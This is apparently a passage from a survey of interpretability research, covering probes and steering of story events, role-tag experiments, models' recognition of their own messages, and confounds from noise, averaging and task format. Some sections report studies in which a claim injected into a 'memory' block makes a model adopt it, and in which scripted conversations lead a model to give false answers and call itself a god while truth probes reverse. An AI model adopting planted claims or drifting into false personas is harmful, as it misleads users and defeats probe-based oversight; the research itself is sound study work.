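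Steering changes a model's activations while the text stays the same, so researchers can separate the effects of the two. Removing information from the activations tests whether the model needs it, and adding information tests whether it is enough to change the output.

For speaker role, researchers can also keep the words the same and change only the role tag around them. A model computes its output from its activations, so if the output changes, the tag must have changed the activations in a way that affects the output. But a tag can change the activations in many ways at once, and the output alone does not show which change was responsible.

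### Predicting the next event

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tests whether a model's activations contain information about events it has not written yet, and whether changing those activations alters the later events. The researchers prompted four instruction-tuned models with "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, picked out 23,355 main events and labelled each as internal (a character learns, feels or decides something important), social (a relationship or someone's standing changes), world-state (the surroundings, a possession or someone's body changes), or a combination of these.

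These events do not cover the whole story, and on average 344 characters of text lie between one and the next. Three people checked the choices in 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 91.9% of GPT-6 Sol's events. A majority also accepted 28.6% of the minor actions and changes mixed in as difficult controls, so the distinction between main and minor events is not clear.

While a model wrote, the researchers saved its activations from every layer at each candidate sentence boundary, which could be closing punctuation, an ellipsis or the end of a line. They used the text that followed to decide which boundaries to keep, rejecting an ellipsis, for example, if the next word was lowercase. The saved activations still came from the boundary itself, before the model had processed any later text. The researchers then selected the boundaries where GPT-6 Sol had marked the end of an event.

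For each model, they trained linear probes on 300 stories to predict the three labels of the next event and of each later event. They used another 100 stories to choose the settings and a layer, and tested the probes on the last 100. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when the true cases come near the top of a ranking. For example, if a probe ranks four events and the two social ones come first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is 0.83. A predictor that gives every event the same score has an average precision equal to the share of true cases.

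The table shows the results for the next event, averaged over the three labels.

| Model | Layer | Activations | Better main text predictor | Last three sentences | Length only | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 22 of 64 | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.541 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20 of 64 | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.520 | 0.430 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 36 of 60 | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.590 | 0.473 |
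| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 21 of 40 | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 0.513 | 0.466 |

The probes clearly beat the constant predictor in all four models for at least the next four events, and in Gemma for the next nine, although the gains generally shrank with distance. Part of the gain comes from position in the story. A predictor that used only the number of sentences and tokens written so far achieved between a quarter and two fifths of the probes' gain for the next event, presumably because certain kinds of event are more common early or late in a story.

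To test whether activations predict events better than the text does, the researchers embedded the story so far with Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model, and trained the same kind of probe on the resulting vectors. One of the two main text predictors used a single vector for the whole text. The other split the text at the ends of events and averaged the vectors of the pieces. The "predictive advantage" is the activation score minus the better text predictor's score. For the next event it was 0.04 to 0.09, and the activations were significantly better than both text predictors in every model. For later events they were never significantly better than both.

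This advantage means that a linear probe can extract the information more easily from the activations than from these particular embeddings. It does not mean that the activations contain something missing from the text, since the model computes them from the prompt and the story so far. A better text predictor might narrow the gap. In three of the models, embedding only the last three sentences did slightly better than the two main text predictors, though still worse than the activations.

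The limit at the next event is plausible because a model's activations at the end of a sentence have to help predict the words that come next, and those words often lead into the next event. An unresolved quarrel may make a later reconciliation more likely, but a text embedding can represent the quarrel about as well as an activation can.

### Steering stories towards social events

The researchers then used the probe for social events to change the stories. They converted its weights into a direction v of length 1 and, at every token from the end of the prompt onwards, replaced the activation x with

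x + ks·v

Here, s is the standard deviation of ordinary activations along v, measured at the end of the first event, and k sets the strength. A negative k pushes the activations in the opposite direction. As a control, the researchers added a random direction of the same length, perpendicular to v.

They used layer 27 of OLMo and generated 100 stories for each condition and steering strength. Without steering, about 40% of the events in an average story were social. The table shows the change in percentage points.

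| Strength (k) | Adding the direction | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 |

The increase from adding the social direction and the decrease from subtracting it were both significant only at the two highest strengths. Adding the random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points at k = 16 and 7.8 points at k = 32, so a large push has some effect whatever its direction. But adding the social direction raised the share, and subtracting it lowered the share much more than the random direction did. The social direction therefore has a specific influence on the kinds of events OLMo writes.

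The shift was so large that it is hard to conclude OLMo normally relies on this direction. Ordinary activations almost never lie 16 standard deviations from the average, and shifts of one or two standard deviations, which are common, had no detectable effect. The model might still use the information if it is spread over several directions, because a small change to one of them would then have little effect.

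The steering affected more than social events. At k = 16, adding the direction lowered the percentage of internal events by 7 points and of world-state events by 10. One event can have several labels, so a higher percentage of one kind does not require lower percentages of the others. At k = 32, the average number of main events fell from 9.1 to 6.6, and seven of the 100 stories had none. GPT-6 Sol also flagged five stories as incoherent and eight as disruptively repetitive. But OLMo wrote more social events, 4.8 per story instead of 3.7, so their higher percentage was not due only to the loss of other events.

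The method failed on Gemma, where the probe had predicted the next event best. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, no steering strength moved the share of social events both up and down as intended. At k = 8, steering in either direction reduced the share, and most of the stories became incoherent. At k = 16 and above, all of them did. The researchers chose OLMo for the main experiment after this pilot, so the positive result comes from the only one of the two models in which steering had already worked. The main experiment also reused the pilot's 30 random seeds.

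Even in OLMo, the result is weak evidence about event boundaries, because the researchers steered the activations at every token. A direction that makes every sentence more about relationships would produce more social events even if it played no part in predicting later events. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* acknowledges that this kind of steering does not show that the state at a particular boundary determines the next event. Changing the activation only at the end of one event would be a better test. If the model stored information about the next event there, the change should affect that event more than the ones after it.

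### An edit on a graph of words

Lubana and colleagues report one causal test. The model reads a random walk over a graph of nine words, similar to the walks between neighbouring words that Hosseini and colleagues used. The researchers then replace the code of the last token with the code of another word. For example, if the walk has reached "apple" and the new code belongs to "milk", a model that uses the code should predict the neighbours of "milk". The model did this for four of the nine words. The test did not involve stories or dialogue.

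This is partial evidence that the codes contain information the model uses, but the result does not require the model to contain a map of the graph. The new code may only identify the current word as "milk". Later layers could then use attention to find earlier occurrences of "milk" in the walk and predict the words that came after it.

A similar edit could test the event blocks in the predictive codes of stories. Researchers could replace the predictive code at the end of Mara's kitchen scene with one from the bus stop, leave the novel code alone, and see whether the model continued the story at the bus stop. They would also need a control edit of the same size, using a predictive code from another point in the kitchen scene.

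### The same claim under a different role tag

Changing a role tag is much easier than editing activations and works on models whose internals are not public. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Self-Correction Illusion* to study why models often fail to point out errors in their own reasoning. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the tasks in which the model continued without correcting it. In the baseline condition, they told the model to check its reasoning and name any mistake. In the other conditions, they gave the same instruction but first repeated the claim, word for word, in a user message, a tool result or a block labelled "memory" in a system message.

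The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. For seven of these combinations, the table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the wrong claim, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B.

| Model and task | Baseline | User message | Tool result | System memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
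| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, logic | 0.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |

At least one of the external placements produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations, or in 9 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The increases for gpt-oss-20b were not significant, but its high baseline left less room for improvement.

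These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the role tag, because the claim appears once in the baseline and twice in the other conditions. Repeating a claim just before the instruction to look for errors could draw attention to it under any tag. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a control with Qwen2.5-72B in which both copies appeared inside the model's reasoning. The model rejected the claim in 23.3% of these cases, compared with 70.0% when the second copy was in the memory block, so repetition explains little of the difference for this model and task.

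Further tests suggest that the word "memory" matters more than the system role. When the label inside the system message was a nonsense word, Qwen rejected the claim in 30.0% of cases, no better than when the claim was in plain brackets with no role (33.3%). Labels such as "note" and "context" raised the figure to between 50% and 53%, and "retrieved" raised it to 63.3%. The model evidently responds to what the label suggests about the claim's source, which is different from tracking the system, user and assistant roles.

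The external copies also had little effect on whether the model solved the problem. Qwen's final answer was correct in 76.7% of baseline cases and 80.0% of cases with the memory block. Llama's was correct in 70.0% and 56.7%, although this drop was not significant. In many baseline cases, the models reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The main effect is therefore on whether a model mentions an error, and a model that doesn't mention one may still have detected it.

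The position of a claim can also affect the answer. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues inserted wrong claims into problems that Qwen had solved correctly. Qwen adopted the claims about 83% of the time when they were in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when they were in an external message. Adding one sentence that told Qwen to treat the memory block as true raised that rate from 3.3% to 70%. The effect of a role tag therefore depends heavily on the surrounding instructions.

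To look for an internal cause, Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe on final-layer vectors from Qwen, averaged over the repeated claim and the instruction, to predict whether the model would reject the claim. The probe was right 57.3% of the time, the same as always predicting "no". Predicting "yes" for the memory block and "no" for every other condition would have been right about 65% of the time. The probe missed this simple pattern even though the vectors came from text that included the block's label, probably because it had only 150 examples with 8,192 numbers each. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what Qwen's activations contain, and Chen and colleagues leave the mechanism unresolved.

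### Transferring the mark of the model's own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the two interventions in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They changed the role tag, measured how the activations changed, and transferred part of that change to a message with a different tag. They use "self" to mean a model's ability to distinguish text in its own role from other text, and they make no claim about experience.

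The researchers wrote 150 neutral texts of about 50 to 65 tokens and placed each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. None of the texts mentions a role or uses "I" or "you". Role probes are trained in a similar way, but when they were applied to real conversations, style often affected their output more than tags did. Here the style is always neutral, so only the tag and its accompanying formatting can indicate the role. The model did not write the texts, so "its own message" means a message that the chat template attributes to the assistant.

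To see whether the assistant version stands apart, Li and colleagues measured the distances between the three versions' activations and computed

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2]

D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and the other two are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from both, R_A is 0.25, and the ratios for user and system are both 1.6. A layer has a "self-index" if the assistant's ratio is the smallest of the three for at least 80% of 75 test texts. A model has a self-index if any layer after the first third meets this threshold, either in the message itself or at the point where the model starts its answer.

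Of the 25 models tested, 13 had a self-index. The 12 without one were Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, MiMo-7B-RL, MiMo-VL-7B, Gemma-4-31B, Seed-OSS-36B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, Moonlight-16B-A3B and Apertus-8B. These models may still represent the assistant role, because the test only checks whether the assistant version differs from the other versions more than those versions differ from each other. A model with a small but consistent difference would fail the test even if a later layer used that difference.

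The researchers also asked each model who had written the message: the model, the user or the system. Seven models answered "you" clearly more often for assistant messages than for user or system messages, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of all seven having a self-index would be 0.004. That calculation treats the models as independent, although several come from the same families.

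Formatting may explain part of this pattern. In all seven models, the chat template puts extra tokens, such as an empty reasoning block, before the text of an earlier assistant message, while the templates of at least seven of the 12 models without an index add nothing. When Li and colleagues removed the empty block for Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the index disappeared from all but nine early layers. With reasoning switched on, the model still answered "you" for 63% of its messages. In the two gpt-oss models, hiding the extra tokens weakened the effect but did not remove it.

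The order of the messages also matters. In the main test, the message came first, although assistants rarely open a conversation. When a user request preceded it, Gemma-4-31B did have an index at the start of its answer, and it recognised assistant messages as its own. Formatting cannot explain this case, because Gemma's template adds nothing extra. The list of models without an index therefore holds only for one arrangement of the messages.

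To test causation, Li and colleagues compared the assistant and user versions of 75 other texts and found, at every layer, the eight directions that capture most of the differences. They then copied an activation's values along these directions from one version to the other and left the rest unchanged. For example, if an activation had two numbers and only the second marked the role, editing a user activation of (3, 1) with an assistant activation of (4, 5) would give (3, 5). The copied values are ones the model actually produces, whereas in OLMo's steering and the experiments that strengthened persona features, the researchers choose how far to push the activations.

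"Removal" gives an assistant message the values from the user version, and "installation" does the reverse. The table shows how often six models answered "you" without an edit and how much of the gap between assistant and user messages each edit closed. Values above 100% mean the edit overshot.

| Model | "You", assistant message | "You", user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation | Gap closed by random removal |
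|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

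Installation is the more informative edit because it can make a model claim as its own a message that still has a user tag. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, it closed more than half of the gap, while copying values along random directions did almost nothing. The values along the eight directions are therefore enough to change the answer in most cases. The evidence is weaker for MiMo and EXAONE, which rarely recognised their own messages before the edit and were also affected by removing random directions. Installation had little effect in GLM, so its answer must depend on more than the eight directions.

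The edits did not damage the models in general. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, with at least 93% accuracy in every condition.

A model could have learned the link between these directions and the word "you" without using the directions for anything else. To check this, Li and colleagues had the models play a number-guessing game. One message announces that its writer has chosen a secret number. If it is an assistant message, the model should reply "Go ahead", and if it is a user message, the model should guess. The model is not asked who wrote the message. They ran the edits only on the nine combinations of model, mode and instructions in which the model already distinguished the two cases and answered a control question.

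In gpt-oss-20b, under the first set of instructions, removal reduced the share of games in which the model acted as the one with the secret number by 53 percentage points, and installation raised it by 56. Across all nine combinations, 13 of the 18 edits changed the model's part in the game in the predicted direction, some only slightly, and the other five had no effect. One of those five was removal in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, although removal had eliminated nearly all of the model's "you" answers. The edits never change the activations of the role tag, so later tokens could still get the role from the tag through attention.

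## Tests against noise, unfamiliar inputs and confounds

Lubana and colleagues altered activations to test whether the event blocks in the predictive code would survive the disturbance. Steering experiments also alter activations, but they do so to see whether the model's output changes.

### Noise in the activations

They added Gaussian noise to the activations for a story before computing the codes. The noise for each entry was a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They repeated this for several values of σ, drew similarity maps, and measured how much of the variance in the noise-free activations each method still explained.

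As the noise level σ grew, the blocks in the predictive code's similarity map became coarser, and the same happened with other stories. The maps for the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs initially had only faint local similarities, while the ReLU SAE's map showed high similarity almost everywhere. With enough noise, each token in all three SAE maps resembled only itself. At that point the SAEs' explained variance had fallen to about zero, while Temporal Feature Analysis lost explained variance more slowly.

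Lubana and colleagues argue that noise switches off weakly active entries in a code, which should make the strongest structure stand out. They compare this effect to heat spreading through a network. Suppose four tokens form a chain, with a link of strength 1 within the first pair, another within the last pair, and a link of strength 0.1 between the pairs. Heat placed on the first token evens out within its pair about 20 times as fast as between the pairs. The temperatures therefore form two groups after a short time and only one after a long time. By this analogy, more noise would reveal larger groups.

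The comparison with heat is loose, because random noise added at one token does not spread to its neighbours. Temporal Feature Analysis connects tokens during encoding only through its attention layer, which standard SAEs lack. Its resistance to noise may therefore come from averaging across tokens. If the noise is independent at each token, an equal average over n tokens reduces its standard deviation from σ to σ/√n. With σ = 1 and n = 25, the standard deviation falls to 0.2, whereas a standard SAE encodes each activation with the full noise. A plain moving average of the raw activations would have much the same advantage.

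Noise would also produce coarser blocks if it hid small differences before large ones. The codes for Mara's kneading and washing may be similar, while the code at the bus stop is quite different, so moderate noise would erase only the distinction between kneading and washing. But steady drift also makes distant tokens differ more than close ones. In a stronger test, people would divide the same stories coarsely and finely, and researchers would check whether the block edges that survive the noise match the coarse boundaries better than evenly spaced cuts do.

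### Noise in the text

Random noise in one layer's activations differs from damage to the text because the researchers add the noise after the model has processed the intact story. A typo enters before the first layer, can split a word into unfamiliar tokens, and can affect the activations of every later token through attention. The model may also use context to correct for it.

Suppose a speech recogniser turns "An hour later" into "An our later". If the model recovers the intended phrase, the event boundary in its activations should stay in the same place. Otherwise, the boundary might appear only at "bus", when the new scene becomes obvious. A test with Gaussian noise cannot show which happens.

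A different test would shuffle the sentences, which keeps the wording of each one but breaks up the events. For example, researchers could alternate sentences from Mara's kitchen with sentences from the bus stop. If the codes follow the situation, they should switch back and forth, and the similarity map should resemble a chequerboard. A code that mostly averages recent tokens would instead settle into a blend of the two scenes.

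### A second model and other layers

Lubana and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The predictive code again had higher similarity within events than across them, and its blocks again became coarser with noise. Lubana and colleagues present these results only as an impression, because the SAEs for Llama had not finished training. The unfinished training weakens the comparison with SAEs more than it weakens the finding that predictive codes form blocks.

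Lubana and colleagues first tried existing SAEs on Gemma and got "wildly inconsistent" results depending on whose they used, so they trained their own on the same data. That makes the comparison fairer, but a low score for one SAE may not apply to all SAEs of that type.

Training was sometimes unstable, so the event results also depend on a successful run. The researchers apparently judged success by how much each part contributed to the reconstruction, a criterion that does not directly favour runs with event blocks. But two successful runs could still divide the same activation differently.

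Lubana and colleagues tested two changes to the design, and both had little effect on reconstruction. The first restricted the attention layer to fewer dimensions. The second gave the predictive and novel codes separate dictionaries, which slightly improved the loss and left the effective dimension of the predictive codes at 20 to 30. These checks covered only reconstruction and dimension, so they don't show whether the event boundaries stay in the same places.

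The novel part dominated at layer 26 of Llama, which could be due to either the layer or the training. Lubana and colleagues favour the layer, and suggest that the assumptions behind SAEs may suit late layers better than middle ones. Researchers could check this without training anything by comparing raw activations within and across events at layers 15 and 26, using pairs of tokens the same distance apart. If the gap between within-event and across-event pairs were equally large at both layers, poor training would be the more likely explanation.

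### Tools trained on base models

The UltraChat experiment used tools trained on base Gemma. To support this choice, Lubana and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, but they describe the transfer as partial.

Good reconstruction would not show that the information about speaker role transfers. In the earlier example of an activation with two numbers, the topic ranges evenly from −100 to 100, with a variance of about 3,333, and the role is 1 or −1, with a variance of 1. An SAE that discarded only the role would still explain 99.97% of the variance. Chat training could plausibly add or strengthen a small component like this, since representing the tags of a particular chat template does little to help a base model predict text.

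The predictive code appeared to separate user from assistant tokens after the transfer, although position could explain much of that result. A fuller test would train one tool on the base model and another on the chat model, then apply each tool to both models' activations on the same chats. If speakers separated as well in the base model's activations as in the chat model's, the pattern would probably come from the text. If they separated only in the chat model's activations, and did so with both tools, chat training would be the likelier source.

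### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Long conversations can also make inputs unfamiliar to a probe. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They wrote yes-or-no questions, paired each with both answers, and recorded the model's activation at "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe on these activations to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones.

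To follow the probe through a conversation, they added up its scores φ for each question q:

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

Each question contributes the score of its factual answer minus the score of the other answer. Scores of 2 and −1 therefore contribute 3. If they later change to −1 and 1, the question contributes −2. A negative margin means the probe now tends to score the other answer higher than the factual one.

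In a warm-up experiment, the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for false answers. After a few turns the margin was negative, even for basic science questions. The probe had evidently learned something closer to "the answer the model should give" than "the true answer". Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day instruction, so it had to find a direction that stayed the same in both cases.

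They tested this probe during two scripted conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises chakras and finally calls itself a god. For general science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same. For questions about the subject of the conversation, it reversed. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracy figures show:

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
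|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

Gemma had not written either conversation, but a version of the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies had a similar effect. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Changes were much smaller after a science fiction story presented as the model's own writing, and the 4B version of Gemma 3 showed little change even after the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues think that the activations adapt to the role the model is playing, without a lasting change in the knowledge stored in the model.

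The reversal may mean that the model stopped using the direction to represent factuality, or that the direction always represented something broader, such as what the current character would assert. In the second case, the direction's meaning is stable, but the researchers mislabeled it. Either way, a fixed probe gives wrong answers later in the conversation on the questions where an error would matter most, and testing its accuracy on general questions would not reveal the problem.

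The experiments concern factuality and ethics, so they do not show that user and assistant directions also reverse. But they suggest that testing role probes only on neutral text, or averaging their accuracy over a whole chat, could miss such a reversal. A better test would report accuracy for each turn and include chats in which the user speaks like an assistant or the two discuss who is who. Event probes may be more reliable in stories, where the changes were small, but there were few stories and they tested a different kind of label.

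Steering has the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations along one direction sometimes changed the answers in opposite ways at different points in a conversation. A direction that makes OLMo write more social events at the start of a story might therefore have a different effect later in the story.

A probe can also depend on how researchers define its label. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) train a probe to separate true statements from the rest, then measure how far its decision boundary moves when they change the definition of truth. The same approach would suit events, since people can divide a story coarsely or finely. If probes trained on coarse and fine boundaries used very different directions, there would be little reason to speak of a single "event boundary direction".

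### Whether averaging creates the event blocks

A more basic objection is that Temporal Feature Analysis might create the blocks it finds. The predictive code is a weighted average of earlier codes, and averages change slowly whatever the model does. Suppose the tokens' codes are independent with mean zero, and each predictive code is the plain average of the last w of them. The expected similarity of two predictive codes k tokens apart is then

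1 − k/w, for k up to w

With w = 20, codes five tokens apart have a similarity of 0.75, even though the text has no structure. This produces a smooth band along the diagonal of the map. Because tokens in the same event tend to be closer together, it also makes average similarity higher within events than across them.

Averaging produced nearly all of the structure in the Persistent SAE's similarity map. The same may not be true of Temporal Feature Analysis, whose weights are determined differently, but this should be tested directly.

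The simplest control is a moving average of the raw activations. If it produced a gap close to the predictive code's, the trained method would add little. The model might still represent events, because averaging can also bring out a faint but real signal. To check, researchers would again have to compare pairs of tokens at equal distances.

As a second control, researchers could train a new version of Temporal Feature Analysis on the activations of an untrained model, with parameters set at random, and look for the same blocks. This would show how much of the block pattern vocabulary and averaging can produce together, much as Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues' random model did for genre.

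A third control is to shuffle either the text or the activations. Shuffled text is nonsense, so the model's activations lose any situation that depends on word order. Shuffling the activations instead preserves the context each one had in the original story, but the attention layer receives them in the wrong order. Smooth paths and clear blocks in both cases would suggest that the method produces them.

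The 2025 version of *Priors in Time* does not apply these controls to the codes. It uses surrogates that remove order or the effect of position, but only for the raw activations. The conference version adds two baselines, random directions and the first token, but uses them to measure how much variance context explains. Comparisons with standard SAEs and the novel code do not replace these controls, because neither averages over earlier tokens.

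Lubana and colleagues trained a version with only the predictive part, so an average of earlier codes had to reconstruct the whole activation. Blocks and events still appeared, but the paths were considerably more winding, the clusters less clear and the attention patterns less coherent. This is some evidence against the simplest form of the objection. If it were right, the paths should have been equally smooth, because the reduced version also averages.

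However, the two versions probably average different tokens. Without a novel code, the attention layer has to reproduce details of the current word, and an earlier occurrence of the same word may be the best source of those details. The comparison shows that the result depends on what the attention layer learns, but not how much of the result would remain in a text without events. Lubana and colleagues also judged these differences from plots.

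The low dimension of the predictive codes does not rule out smoothing either. A text of 500 tokens has only 25 separate windows of 20 tokens, so averages over such windows would also vary in few independent ways. However, Hosseini and colleagues report straighter paths in the raw activations of language models' deep layers, which they measured without averaging over earlier tokens. Some smoothness therefore comes from the models themselves, although a smooth path need not contain event boundaries.

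### Labels that coincide with format

Even without averaging, a clear separation can come from the wrong feature. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 problems from three public test sets to Qwen3-14B. Each set represented one type of reasoning: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy, and a UMAP plot showed three separate clusters.

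A second probe necessarily identified the source of each problem with the same accuracy, because each type of problem came from its own source. The sets also differ in many other ways. LogiQA problems, for example, come with a passage and four possible answers, while αNLI problems have two. The probe was still nearly perfect when Sahoo and colleagues used only the two sets with four answers, so the number of answers cannot fully explain its accuracy.

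Sahoo and colleagues then predicted each activation from its source, the number of answers and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what remained had an accuracy of about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

That conclusion goes too far, because removing the source also removes the type of reasoning. Suppose two deductive problems have activations of 5 and 7, and two inductive ones have 1 and 3. Subtracting each set's average leaves −1 and 1 in both cases, so no probe can separate the two types. This would happen even if the original activations measured reasoning perfectly. The experiment shows that reasoning and format cannot be distinguished in these data, and that undermines the usual interpretation of the 100% figure.

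Their steering test is also less conclusive than it looks. Steering towards a type of reasoning restored accuracy in 40.0% of cases, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The reported p-value of 0.286 implies that five of the random directions did at least as well. With only 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a direction had to beat all of them to be significant at the 5% level.

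Events and roles can both coincide with format. When one event in a story contains a Python program and the next does not, a probe can tell the events apart by recognising code. In ordinary chats, questions and answers differ in length, wording and layout. Subtracting format from the activations afterwards would also remove real role information wherever the two coincide. A better approach is to remove the correlation from the data, as in role probing, which places the same passage under every role tag. For events, this would mean writing pairs of stories with nearly the same words and format, where only one story has a boundary at a given point.

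### Dividing credit between correlated features

Researchers cannot always create such balanced data. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, propose a way to compare features that occur together. An ordinary probe predicts a feature from an activation. Their encoding probe does the reverse and uses many features at once to reconstruct the activation, with a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. They measure its error on new data as

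unexplained variance = (squared error left over) / (total variation) = 1 − R²

Then they leave out one set of features, refit the regression, and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. The rise shows what that set contributes beyond the others.

The following invented figures for a collection of chats show how this could work with role and position:

| Features used | Unexplained variance | Rise |
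|---|---|---|
| Words, position and role | 0.40 | none |
| Words and position | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Words and role | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Here role alone accounts for 0.01 and position alone for 0.08. Either of them can explain the remaining 0.06, and the regression cannot attribute it to one or the other. If role and position coincided exactly, leaving out just one of them would not change the fit, and the method could not separate them. UltraChat excerpts with one question and one answer come fairly close to this, so an encoding probe would need chats with many turns.

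Shen and colleagues tested the idea on wav2vec2, a speech model, and BERT. By "speaker" they mean the person whose voice is on the recording, not a role in a conversation. In the basic version of wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker more accurately (94.5%) than the speech sound (70.3%), each at its best layer. But in every layer, leaving out speech sounds or acoustic features such as pitch raised the encoding probe's error more than leaving out the speaker did.

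The result was very different in a version trained further to identify speakers. Leaving out the speaker raised the unexplained variance in the top layers to nearly 1. Leaving out speech sounds made almost no difference, although an ordinary probe could still detect them there. In BERT, word features contributed more than grammar features, but the grammar features still explained something that the word features could not.

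A ranking of features by the variance they explain depends on how researchers describe each feature. A set of hundreds of detailed measurements can explain more than a single yes-or-no label, even if the label matters just as much. A linear regression can miss nonlinear relationships, and a feature that explains little variance may still strongly affect the model's output. For events, a fair comparison would need good descriptions of vocabulary, position and sentence endings, because the regression could attribute any effects they miss to the event label.
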